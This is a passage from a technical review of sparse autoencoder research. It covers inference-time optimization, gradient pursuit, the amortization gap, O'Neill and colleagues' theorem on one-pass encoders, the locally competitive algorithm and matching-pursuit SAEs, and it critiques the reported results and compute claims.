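A trained encoder has one average L0, so each SAE gave a single point on the encoders' frontier. The search can stop after any number of atoms, so each dictionary gave a curve. At a given L0, the search generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did. Smith mentions similar results at other sites and in larger models but doesn't present them.

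As a baseline, Smith ran the search over a dictionary of random directions, equal in size to the SAE's. It performed very poorly, so gradient pursuit can't build good reconstructions out of arbitrary directions. But this is a weak test of the SAE's dictionary, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Any dictionary fitted to them should beat a random one, whether or not its atoms match features the model uses.

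The comparison slightly disadvantaged the search, which had to use the same number of atoms for every token. A ReLU encoder can use more latents on complicated tokens and fewer on simple ones while keeping the same average. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes fixing the number as likely suboptimal, although its own TopK design does so too.

Another bias, probably more important, favors the search. ReLU encoders often give many latents small values that hardly affect the reconstruction but still count towards L0. Suppose an encoder activates 99 latents on some token and only 40 of them matter. A search that picked exactly those 40, with the same coefficients, would reconstruct the activation almost as well at an L0 of 40, which would look like a large improvement even though the search had found nothing new. Gradient pursuit produces few such small values because it picks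 the atom with the largest inner product at every step, so even the last atom it picks usually gets a substantial coefficient. Smith acknowledges that this may have biased the results.

The frontier also mixes the effects of the search and the dictionary. If searching over one SAE's dictionary beats another SAE's encoder at an L0 of 20, the improvement may come from either or both. Estimating the amortization gap requires comparing the search and the encoder on the same dictionary, at the encoder's own L0.

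### The dictionary trained at an L0 of 99

The dictionary from an SAE whose encoder had an L0 of 99 performed best in the experiment, even when the search used far fewer atoms. With about 20 atoms per token, it recovered more of the loss than an SAE trained to use about 20 latents.

Smith also tested this without gradient pursuit, by keeping the encoders and setting all but the k largest activations on each token to zero. This supported a similar conclusion, so the result is not specific to gradient pursuit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* independently reports that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only its largest activations is sometimes more efficient than training it with a stronger penalty. Smith suggested that researchers should perhaps train SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reduce it later, by ITO or by keeping only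 the top k activations.

Two things might explain why a denser SAE would learn better atoms for sparse codes. First, many of its 99 active latents may have negligible values, so the number it relies on could be much closer to the L0 of the search. Second, the L1 penalty can push atoms away from their best directions, and an SAE with a higher L0 has had a weaker penalty.

Smith repeated the test later that month in an appendix to the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Gated SAEs, comparing dictionaries from ordinary and Gated SAEs at three target values of L0. The best ordinary dictionary was again one trained at an L0 of about 99. Even for codes of 10 atoms, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than one trained at 10. But Gated dictionaries often did best near the L0 they were trained at. The best of them, trained at an L0 of about 20 to 30, was comparable to the best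 ordinary dictionary.

The benefit of training at a high L0 may therefore be specific to ordinary L1-trained SAEs. Both explanations fit this pattern, since Gated SAEs have a threshold that removes most tiny activations and a penalty that does not act directly on the coefficients. The gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most target values of L0, so part of Gated SAEs' improvement over ordinary ones comes from better atoms rather than the encoder.

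### Strong and weak activations

Even with the same dictionary and the same L0, the search typically chose different latents than the encoder did. Smith compared the two methods on one latent, chosen arbitrarily but checked for interpretability, in an SAE with an L0 of about 40. The search also used 40 atoms per token. The latent's values under the two methods were highly correlated where the feature was strongly present but barely correlated where it was weak.

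We would expect some of this drop in correlation from any two noisy measurements. If each method estimates the true strength with an independent error of standard deviation 1, and the true strengths have a standard deviation of 10, the two estimates correlate at 0.99. Among weak activations, where the true strengths might have a standard deviation of only 1, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.5.

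Smith did not know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the two methods detected weak but real features differently. Noise is plausible for the encoder because superposition noise can push an absent feature's latent above zero. A search avoids some of these false positives but can make other errors, such as selecting d₃ in the three-atom example.

Smith also inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability between the encoder's activations and those found by ITO. This is very weak evidence because the sample was so small. If ITO made a quarter of all latents harder to interpret, someone who inspected five at random would still have about a 24% chance of seeing none of the affected ones, and someone who inspected ten would have about a 6% chance.

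A study of Gated SAEs by Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives an idea of how many judgments such a comparison needs. Raters judged whether 342 latents from gated and ordinary SAEs were interpretable, without knowing which kind each came from. With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), which was not enough to establish that either kind was more interpretable.

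A blinded study of ITO with the same design might miss the relevant differences, because the raters had to look for an explanation that fitted a latent's highest-activating examples, and the encoder and the search seem to agree on those. To find out whether ITO makes weak activations more or less meaningful, raters would have to see examples from the whole activation range, including those where only one of the two methods activates the latent. Smith did not think the evidence justified using ITO as a drop-in replacement for the encoder.

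### Better coefficients or a better support

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that the search was mostly relearning the encoder. In the commenter's view, the search recognizes interpretable features no better than the encoder does, and improves the reconstruction by "doing fiddly uninterpretable things at low activation levels." The commenter proposed setting all activations below a small threshold, such as 3, to zero in both the encoder's code and the search's, then checking whether the search still does better.

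Smith was confident that it would. In the team's earlier comparisons, gradient pursuit had consistently beaten two simpler corrections. One rescaled the encoder's activations to compensate for shrinkage, and the other kept the encoder's k largest activations and refitted their values for each token.

The refitted top-k code is a good control because it uses the same dictionary and number of atoms as the search, drops the tiny activations that inflate L0, and has the best coefficients for its selected atoms. If gradient pursuit still reconstructs better, it must be choosing better atoms for reconstruction. However, Smith gave no figures in the reply, so it does not show how much of the original gain remains after refitting. The encoder was also not trained for this use, since its training optimized the full code rather than the best k latents.

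The reply did not include the threshold test. Smith expected it to make little difference, because gradient pursuit tends to give a large coefficient to any atom it selects. Smith also suggested that the reader's suspicion applies to ordinary encoders: their small activations are probably not very interpretable either, since their structure makes it hard to stop interference from activating latents by mistake.

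As the three-atom example showed, atoms that give a better reconstruction are not necessarily the right features. Smith did not claim that the search chose more interpretable atoms, and said it seemed "a little artificial" that gradient pursuit almost always adds an atom orthogonal to the ones it already has. More precisely, the residual is nearly orthogonal to the chosen atoms, so the search tends to pass over others that resemble them.

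This can make it miss a feature that is clearly present. Suppose two features have directions with a dot product of 0.9 and are both present at strength 1, and a third feature, orthogonal to both, is present at strength 0.2. The first step selects one of the similar pair and gives it a coefficient of 1.9. The other's inner product with the residual is then only 0.19, so the second step selects the weak third feature, whose inner product is 0.2. The squared error after two steps is 0.19, whereas selecting both similar features would have reduced it to 0.04. Closely related concepts could well have directions this similar, in which case this bias would affect which concepts appear in a short code.

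Smith still thought it was worth training dictionaries with gradient pursuit and dropping the SAE framework altogether. The 2023 argument for a weak encoder seemed reasonable to Smith, who had seen no empirical evidence for or against it.

In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested the effect of refitting the coefficients while keeping the support (the set of active latents) fixed. Refitting noticeably improved both the reconstructions and the language model's predictions for ReLU and TopK SAEs, although only the ReLU SAEs showed shrinkage. The paper distinguishes this procedure from Google DeepMind's ITO, which also searches for a new support.

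Refitting closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between ReLU and TopK SAEs. The rest must come from the choice of latents or from the atoms, and the test can't separate these, because each SAE has its own dictionary. Smith's control separates them better because it compares two choices of latents over the same dictionary, though only the June paper shows the size of its effects.

In the synthetic experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, refitting removed 91% of the squared error of an L1-trained SAE and 65% of that of a TopK SAE. The TopK SAE's coefficients changed by only −0.05% on average, evidently because the encoder had set some too high and others too low, and these errors cancelled in the average. A search can therefore still improve the coefficients substantially when the encoder has no shrinkage.

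Before refitting, the L1-trained SAE had an average error of about 0.0143 and the TopK SAE about 0.0106. If the percentages above apply to these averages, refitting would have reduced them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the L1-trained SAE would have had the lower error, contrary to the earlier result. But the percentages are probably much too high for language models. The activations in this experiment had only eight dimensions and the codes about four atoms, so refitting could adjust the reconstruction along half of all dimensions. In a language model, an SAE might use 60 atoms in a space of several thousand dimensions, so better coefficients are much less able to make up for a poor choice of atoms.

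### Gated and JumpReLU encoders

If the search mainly corrected shrinkage, it should help little when the encoder no longer shrinks its coefficients. In Smith's tests, the gain was indeed much smaller for Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage as the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions must be rescaled to minimize their error. This factor was close to 1 for Gated SAEs, whereas ordinary SAEs produced reconstructions that were systematically too small, increasingly so under stronger penalties. The appendix plots each type's encoders against the search over its best dictionary, and the two are much closer for Gated SAEs.

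Shrinkage explains only part of the difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also froze the encoder and decoder directions of ordinary SAEs and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage but brought the SAEs only a little closer to the performance of Gated SAEs. Gated training must therefore improve the directions too, including those the encoder uses to detect features, so the search has less to correct. They add that pruning weak activations, which takes little compute, might narrow the remaining gap, since ordinary SAEs have no threshold to remove them.

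*Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs for language models, describes how the ReLU itself can cause coefficients to be underestimated. Suppose that interference gives an absent feature's latent a value of 0.3. A ReLU encoder can set this to zero with a bias of −0.3, but the same bias also lowers the latent's value from 1 to 0.7 when the feature is present at full strength. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 1 unchanged. The paper found that, at any given L0, JumpReLU SAEs were more faithful than Gated SAEs and at least as faithful as TopK SAEs.

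JumpReLU SAEs are thus a harder test for ITO than the SAEs in Smith's first experiment. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran this test in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (this Smith is Logan Smith, not Lewis Smith). They used SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They chose SAEs of several widths from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, all with an L0 of about 60. They kept each dictionary and ran gradient pursuit with exactly as many atoms for each token as the SAE's encoder had used.

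This comparison is cleaner than Smith's sweep because it matches L0 token by token, so neither method can gain by distributing its atoms better across tokens. Both methods use the same dictionary, and the JumpReLU threshold limits the tiny activations that inflate an encoder's L0.

Gradient pursuit reduced the fraction of variance unexplained by 3 to 5%. Engels and colleagues do not specify whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If an SAE left 25% of the variance unexplained, a relative reduction would lower that to about 24%, and a reduction in percentage points would lower it to between 20% and 22%. The gain is modest at best, and very small if the reduction is relative.

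The search needs a lot of computation to achieve that gain. For one of these SAEs, with 16,000 latents and 3,584-dimensional activations, 60 steps of dense gradient pursuit take about 7 billion multiply-adds per token, compared with roughly 9 billion for running the language model. Storing the Gram matrix would reduce the search to about 90 million.

Engels and colleagues also examined which kind of error the search removes. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. The part the map predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. Pure shrinkage is entirely linear error. For example, if the reconstruction is 0.9x, the error is 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so nearly all the improvement was in the linear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that the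 search may be correcting "easy" errors such as shrinkage.

They did not test this explanation directly, but they found some support for it: Gemma Scope reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the activations, despite the JumpReLU. However, an imperfect reconstruction is normally too short even without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that if no rescaling can improve an SAE's reconstructions, their mean squared length equals that of the activations minus the mean squared error. An SAE that left 19% of the squared length unexplained would therefore give reconstructions about 10% too short without any shrinkage. Shrinkage is also only part of linear error. If the linear map had only been undoing shrinkage, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. A simple check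 would be to multiply the encoder's reconstructions by the best constant and measure how much of the 3 to 5% improvement gradient pursuit could still provide.

When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the SAEs became wider. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and automated scoring rated their latents as less interpretable by about five percentage points. Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear error probably does not consist of features that the original SAEs have yet to learn. The failure of gradient pursuit to reduce it suggests that weak encoders are not the main cause, but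 gradient pursuit is itself a greedy approximation, and a stronger search over the same atoms might remove more of the error.

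## Late 2024 to 2025: proving and measuring the encoder's shortfall

In a paper released in November 2024 and presented in revised form at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder must fail on some inputs. They also compared encoders on artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a language model's activations. Per-input inference recovered the features best, but only with a better dictionary than the one their SAE learned.

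### The theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder that multiplies an activation x by a matrix W and applies a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code z, even under conditions where some algorithm can. In their setting, x = Dz has n dimensions and there are m features, with m greater than n. Each input contains at most k features, where k is at least 2. If D has the restricted isometry property and n is at least k log(m/k), compressed sensing guarantees that some algorithm can recover z from x.

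The proof concerns the encoder's pre-activations, the m numbers Wx before the ReLU. Since x = Dz, they equal Az, where A = WD. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the amount that feature j, at strength 1, adds to latent i's pre-activation. An encoder that always returned the true code would lead to a contradiction:

1. When feature i is present alone at strength 1, latent i must have the value 1, so Aᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When features i and j are both present at strength 1, latent i must still have the value 1. Its pre-activation is now Aᵢᵢ + Aᵢⱼ, so Aᵢⱼ = 0.
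3. The same goes for every pair of features, so A is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But A is a product of W and D, which passes through only n dimensions, so its rank is at most n.

Three atoms in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, show why the proof needs pairs of features. The dot product of any two atoms is −0.5. If W = Dᵀ and only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU produces the correct code. If the first two features are present at strength 1, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder activates the right latents at half their true strength. Doubling W would correct this code but make the codes for single features twice as large as they should be.

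O'Neill and colleagues left out biases to keep the proof simple and state that the result also holds with them. A bias adds the same amount to latent i on every input, so it drops out of the comparison in the second step. The argument also covers TopK and JumpReLU, because they too leave the values of active latents unchanged. The underlying difficulty is that the encoder uses one matrix for every input. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the related argument that sharing one encoder across all inputs conflicts with finding the best code for each.

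### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem puts no lower bound on the size of the gap. It would hold even if the encoder's coefficients were wrong by only one part in a billion, on a single pair of features. It also does not imply that the encoder picks the wrong latents. In the three-atom example, refitting the two active coefficients by least squares would give the true code.

The proof also assumes that every feature can occur alone and that every two features can occur together, which may not be true of real data. If two features never occur together, the second step does not apply to them, and Aᵢⱼ can stay negative without causing any error. Many pairs of text features probably never occur on the same token, so an encoder might in principle be exact on most of the inputs that a language model processes. The theorem rules out an encoder that is exact on all k-sparse codes, but experiments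 are needed to measure how well one does on typical codes.

Mencattini and colleagues say that a gap of zero requires an encoder expressive enough to return an optimal code for every activation, and training that finds such an encoder. The theorem is about the first condition only. An SAE can also fall short because of poor training, and an experiment that compares a trained encoder with a search measures both shortfalls together.

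### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

For most of their experiments, O'Neill and colleagues generated eight-dimensional activations from 16 features. Each input contained exactly three features, with normally distributed coefficients, plus some noise. For these sizes, k log(m/k) is about 5, so eight dimensions satisfy the theorem's condition. They scored the methods by MCC, separately for codes and atoms.

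They compared an SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, full sparse coding, and ITO over the SAE's dictionary. The MLP encoder has a hidden layer between the activation and the code, so it applies two or more matrices instead of one. Full sparse coding learns its own dictionary and finds every code by gradient descent.

The first experiment trained the encoders on the true codes, so they did not have to learn a dictionary. Only the SAE encoder and the MLP can be trained this way. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The SAE encoder thus did clearly worse even when trained on the right answers, and the inputs were drawn at random, not chosen to be difficult.

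They repeated this experiment with 1,000 features, 20 of them active at once, in 200 dimensions and with 500,000 data points. The gap widened. This larger run is closer to the conditions in a language model, but it again compared only SAEs and MLPs and did not include ITO.

How closely either setting resembles a language model depends partly on superposition noise. If k features are active in n dimensions and their directions are random, the noise on an absent feature's latent is typically about √(k/n) times the strength of the active features. This ratio is 0.61 in the small setting and 0.32 in the larger one, and it would be 0.22 for GPT-2 Small, with about 36 active latents in 768 dimensions. Interference is therefore unusually strong in the small setting. The gap still grew in the larger setting, perhaps because it had 980 absent features instead of 13, each of which could activate falsely.

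The second experiment gave every method the true dictionary and is the paper's most direct measurement of the amortization gap. The MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. ITO, which started from the SAE's codes and improved them step by step, scored highest. MCC is based on correlations, which do not change when all of a latent's values grow by the same factor, so merely scaling up shrunken coefficients would not have raised the score. This version of ITO also kept the L1 penalty. The improvement must therefore have come from better relative values or better supports.

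In the third experiment, the methods also had to learn the dictionary, as they would on real activations. O'Neill and colleagues used 1,024 training inputs and 1,024 test inputs, and averaged the results over five runs of 100,000 steps. This time ITO hardly helped. The SAE, the SAE with ITO and the MLPs had similar MCCs for their codes, with the MLPs slightly ahead, while sparse coding scored over 10% higher. Sparse coding and the MLPs also learned atoms about 10% better than the SAE's.

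The same kind of search gave the best codes with the true dictionary but almost no improvement with a learned one. The simplest explanation is that the SAE's atoms were too far from the true features for better inference to matter. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later found the same bottleneck. The search can't have been very weak, since it came first with the true dictionary. But O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated ITO, because they minimized the L1-penalized loss by gradient steps and used no pursuit algorithm.

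Their inspection of the learned dictionaries supports the same conclusion. Without a constraint on the atoms' lengths, SAEs and MLPs learned many pairs of atoms with overlaps close to 1, whereas the overlaps in sparse coding's dictionary looked close to zero. A search can't reliably distinguish near-duplicate atoms. Fixing the atoms' lengths, as the main experiments did, reduced the problem. However, the near-zero overlaps are partly an artifact of a softmax, which exaggerates differences, that O'Neill and colleagues applied before displaying them. The actual overlaps can't all be near zero, because any 16 unit vectors in eight dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.26 in absolute value.

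Sparse coding also outperformed the SAE in nearly all the other combinations of m, n and k tested. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible, as expected if the SAE's encoder were failing to use recoverable information. At a given L0, sparse coding had only slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE but a clearly higher MCC, so comparing reconstruction errors alone would have missed most of the difference.

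When they replaced gradient descent in their sparse coding with least-angle regression, a classical algorithm that solves the L1-penalized problem exactly, the MCC for both codes and atoms rose well above that of all their own implementations. The 10% lead therefore understates what per-input inference with dictionary learning can achieve on such data.

### What the better codes cost

The ICML abstract promises "substantial performance gains with minimal compute increases".

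In the paper's lay summary, O'Neill and colleagues tie this claim to MLP encoders, which they describe as using "only slightly more computation" than an SAE. That description does not apply to ITO. By their formulas, an SAE takes 4mn + m floating-point operations per input, including the decoder, and each step of ITO takes 4mn + 2n + 11m. One step therefore takes about as much computation as a full pass through the SAE, and somewhat more when the dictionary is very small.

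They do not state how many steps their ITO took. For 100 steps, the number they used for per-input inference on GPT-2, the formulas give these operations per input:

| Method | 16 atoms, 8 dimensions | 16,896 atoms, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 528 | 52 million |
| MLP encoder | 12,816 (256 hidden units) | 324 million (8,448 hidden units) |
| ITO, 100 steps | 70,544 | 5.2 billion |

At the GPT-2 sizes, the MLP encoder needs about six times as much computation as the SAE, and ITO about 100 times as much. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and needs roughly 250 million operations per token, so 100 steps of ITO on one layer would take about as much computation as running the model 20 times. "Minimal" understates the computation the MLP needs and is wrong for ITO, at least with dense arithmetic.

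The phrase better fits the paper's plots of MCC against total operations, because those totals include training. In the first experiment, MLPs of every width overtook the SAE's final score at about the same total. In the third, sparse coding used about as many operations as the MLP with 256 hidden units. But these totals cover only about a thousand test inputs. Encoding billions of tokens means running inference billions of times, while the training compute stays the same. The printed training formulas also scale some terms with the number of inputs and leave others unscaled, so the totals are only a rough guide.

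### The locally competitive algorithm

For GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues used a form of sparse coding that they call a locally competitive algorithm (LCA). The algorithm comes from neuroscience, where Olshausen's *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* describes it as a system of many neuron-like units that work in parallel and inhibit one another.

Each latent has an internal state uᵢ, and its coefficient is zᵢ = T(uᵢ), where T is the soft threshold that ISTA uses. *Convergence Speed of a Dynamical System for Sparse Recovery* (2013) gives the equation for the states, which with D as the dictionary reads

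τ du/dt = Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z

The first term drives each latent by its atom's inner product with the activation. The second makes the state decay, and τ sets the speed of the whole process. The third makes latents compete, with each active latent j lowering the state of latent i by zⱼ times the dot product of their atoms. Latents below the threshold have a coefficient of zero, so they do not inhibit others.

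In the earlier example with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (1, 0.5), the second latent receives an input of 0.5 from the activation. With λ = 0.1, the third latent's coefficient settles at 0.806, which lowers the second's state by 0.6 × 0.806, to about 0.017. This is below the threshold of λ/2 = 0.05, so the second latent stays inactive even though its feature is present. ISTA found the same wrong code. The two methods agree in general because the states stop changing when u = z + Dᵀ(x − Dz), which is also the condition for a minimum of the L1-penalized loss.

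*Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell, 2011) proved that the LCA converges to that minimum whenever it is unique, and that under mild conditions it reaches the final support in finite time. The speed of convergence depends on which latents become active along the way. *Convergence Speed of a Dynamical System for Sparse Recovery* derives an exponential rate of (1 − d)/τ, where d acts as a restricted isometry constant for those latents only. If many overlapping latents become active before the competition suppresses them, d can approach 1 and convergence slows.

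A standard LCA sets most coefficients to exactly zero, as *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* describes. In the version O'Neill and colleagues ran, most coefficients were extremely small but none was exactly zero. In some of their synthetic experiments they passed the codes through an exponential function, which is never zero, and they may have done the same here.

### GPT-2 Small

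O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text: an SAE, an MLP encoder with its own decoder, and the LCA. Each learned a dictionary of 16,896 atoms with the same L1 penalty weight. The LCA ran 100 inference steps per batch, and its L0 counts only coefficients above 0.00001.

| Method | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
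|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.66 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.13 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.56 | none | about 0.6 |

The LCA used 48% fewer latents than the SAE, with 15% more error. These are single points on different frontiers, so they don't show which method has the better frontier. An SAE with a stronger penalty would use fewer latents and have a higher error. If its error at an L0 of 18.56 were 0.08, the LCA would be better at that L0, but if it were 0.065, the SAE would be. Using the same penalty weight doesn't make the points comparable, because it led to very different L0 values. The MLP encoder had both a lower error and a lower L0 than the SAE, so it improves on this SAE.

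The LCA may also have had room to improve, since O'Neill and colleagues did not optimize it for an experiment of this size and attribute its weaker results mainly to poor training. Its L0 also depends on the chosen cutoff, though the coefficients below 0.00001 are too small to affect the reconstruction much.

None of this measures the amortization gap on GPT-2, because each method had its own dictionary. The paper does not test ITO on a language model.

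### The claim of greater interpretability

The F1 scores in the table come from automated interpretability scoring of 500 random latents per method, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both explainer and judge. The explainer was given the ten tokens that activated a latent most strongly and the output tokens that its atom promotes or suppresses most. The judge was given at least five new examples that activated the latent and five that did not. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of activating examples it identifies.

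O'Neill and colleagues first summarized their results as "similar interpretability" for advanced encoders, but in the ICML abstract they write that more expressive encoders achieve "greater interpretability". Only the MLP results support the stronger claim, and the MLP is an amortized encoder that computes each code in one pass. The LCA, the only method tested that optimized each code separately, scored about the same as the SAE.

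Even that tie is weak evidence. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a judge who always answered yes would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The median F1 was only about 0.6, so the judge may have learned little from either method's explanations, and the test could easily have missed a difference between the methods.

The MLP's lead is harder to dismiss, but the reported statistics contain an error or an omission. O'Neill and colleagues give a value of 1,856 for the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores differ. That statistic is always smaller than the number of scores, and 500 latents for each of three methods make only 1,500. With medians of 0.83 and 0.6 in groups this large, the difference would probably still be significant if calculated correctly. The reason for it is less clear, and O'Neill and colleagues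 say it needs investigation. The MLP may have scored higher because it learned more latents for common words, which are easy to describe. The paper's examples include latents for "to" before an infinitive and for "than" in comparisons, but it prints only three per method.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the assumption that interpretability requires simple encoders. The scores are evidence against the idea that a stronger encoder must produce latents that people can't describe, but they don't settle the 2023 worry about features that the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues answer that a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and other computation, so a one-pass encoder is needlessly restrictive. This argument addresses how complex the features may be, but the worry is about how the next layer reads them. An MLP encoder with one hidden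 layer is also only slightly more complex than a layer of the network, so its success provides little evidence about a search of 100 steps.

The explanations relied on each latent's strongest activations. O'Neill and colleagues recommend that future work sample from the whole activation range, since latents may be less specific when weakly active.

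## 2025: autoencoders trained with matching pursuit

ITO searches over a dictionary that an SAE learned together with its own encoder. In O'Neill and colleagues' synthetic experiments, such a search hardly improved the codes, and the best codes came from sparse coding, which learns its dictionary while searching over it. In 2025 two groups built dictionaries for matching pursuit from the start. Costa, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduced the MP-SAE, which uses matching pursuit as its encoder and learns the dictionary by gradient descent through the search. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, used no gradient descent and instead filled the dictionary with activations that matching pursuit had reconstructed badly. MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations of vision models better than ordinary SAEs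 at the same L0, while ITDA was somewhat less accurate but took much less compute to train.

### Gradients through the search

An MP-SAE has no encoder weights. It subtracts the offset b from the activation, runs T steps of matching pursuit over the dictionary D, and multiplies the resulting code by D to get the reconstruction. Since D is used for both encoding and decoding, an MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE of the same width. Each step picks one atom, and if an atom is picked twice, its two coefficients are added together, so the L0 is at most T. Because this limit replaces the L1 penalty, an MP-SAE avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

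Classical dictionary learning alternates between finding codes for the current dictionary and improving the atoms with those codes held fixed. Costa and colleagues, in a workshop paper that accompanies the main MP-SAE paper, instead unroll the search for codes, treating its T steps as T layers of a neural network with shared weights. The forward pass finds the code, and the backward pass sends the reconstruction error back through all the steps to update D. Picking the best atom is not differentiable, so the backward pass holds the choices fixed and computes gradients only through the inner products and subtractions.

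A two-step search shows the effect of passing the gradient through the loop. Let c be the dot product of the two chosen atoms, z₂ the second coefficient and η the learning rate. With the codes held fixed, a gradient step on this input changes a small c by about −2ηz₂²c, which brings the atoms closer to a right angle. Passing the gradient through the loop doubles this change to about −4ηz₂²c, because the gradient then includes the first atom's effect on the residual used to compute the second coefficient. Training thus separates atoms that the search uses together, but this effect does not apply to similar atoms that it never uses for the same input.

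Atoms that the search does not pick get no gradient. In the vision experiments, the developers slightly raised the score of any latent that had been inactive for a whole batch, so that it might be picked again.

Training this way takes a lot of compute, because the search multiplies the residual by the full dictionary T times to choose its atoms. The backward pass takes less, since it involves only the chosen atoms. A stored Gram matrix goes out of date with every update, but by the operation counts given earlier, recomputing it would still reduce the arithmetic in the forward pass for batches of more than about m/(2k) activations. With 85 atoms chosen from 32,768, that threshold is about 190 activations, and the vision experiments used batches of 8,000.

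The search ran for a fixed number of steps in most experiments, but in the synthetic one it ran until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the support stopped changing. The check on the support is there to prevent infinite loops, which can occur because the published algorithm picks the largest signed inner product. In the earlier three-atom example, the search is left with a residual of (0, −0.16). The largest inner product is then 0, for d₁, so the algorithm would keep adding 0 to d₁'s coefficient forever.

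### What the algorithm guarantees

*From Flat to Hierarchical* restates three properties of matching pursuit that Mallat and Zhang established in 1993. Two follow directly from the update rule described earlier. The residual is always orthogonal to the atom chosen last, and a step with coefficient z lowers the squared error by z², so the error never rises. In the vision experiments, atoms could have a length s less than one. The residual is then only approximately orthogonal to the last atom, but the step still lowers the squared error, by (2 − s²)z².

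The third property is that the reconstruction converges, as the number of steps grows, to the best approximation any combination of atoms can give. Mallat and Zhang proved this for a search that compares absolute values. It does not hold for the signed version, which stalled in the example above even though the dictionary can reproduce x exactly.

The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest atom. Selecting the next atom with coefficient w changes the residual's inner product with the previous one from zero to −wc, where c is again the dot product of the two atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit would keep all these products at zero. The developers report that MP-SAE residuals are nonetheless often nearly orthogonal to all the atoms chosen so far. Even when the residual is orthogonal to the last atom, the next atom may not be. In the three-atom example, the search picks d₁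 right after d₃, and their dot product is 0.8.

The guarantee that the error never rises is more useful in practice, since it lets a user choose L0, the number of active latents, after training by running more or fewer steps. When the developers varied L0 at inference on DINOv2, a vision model, the MP-SAE's error fell steadily as L0 grew. ReLU SAEs stopped improving because they cannot use more latents than their encoders activate, and TopK SAEs could get worse because their decoders had adapted to sums of exactly k atoms.

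However, the guarantee holds for matching pursuit over any dictionary, including one from a TopK SAE. The experiment compares matching pursuit only with one-pass encoders, so it does not show that a dictionary needs MP-SAE training to offer this flexibility. Training does affect how much the extra steps reduce the error. In a preliminary experiment on a small language model trained on children's stories, the fully trained MP-SAE's error kept falling as it used more than the 100 latents used in training, but early in training the error leveled off as latents were added.

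### The argument from hierarchy

The developers' main reason for the design is that concepts often form hierarchies. They start from work by Park and colleagues on how neural networks represent such concepts: a parent such as "animal" and a child such as "dog" tend to have orthogonal directions, while concepts on the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", may overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* turns this into a definition. Assign each atom dᵢ a level ℓ(i) in the hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

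dᵢᵀdⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Atoms on the same level may have any dot product, whereas the usual assumption behind SAEs is that all features are nearly orthogonal. The condition on atoms from different levels is stricter than Park and colleagues' observation about parents and children, because "plant" must be orthogonal to "dog" even though "plant" is not its parent.

Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a dot product of 0.6, and an encoder scores each latent by its atom's inner product with the activation. The dog latent scores 0.5 when the activation contains only "dog" at strength 0.5, but 0.6 when it contains only "cat" at strength 1, so no threshold can accept the first and reject the second. Matching pursuit correctly picks "dog" in the first case and "cat" in the second, and doesn't add the other atom because subtracting the correct one leaves no residual.

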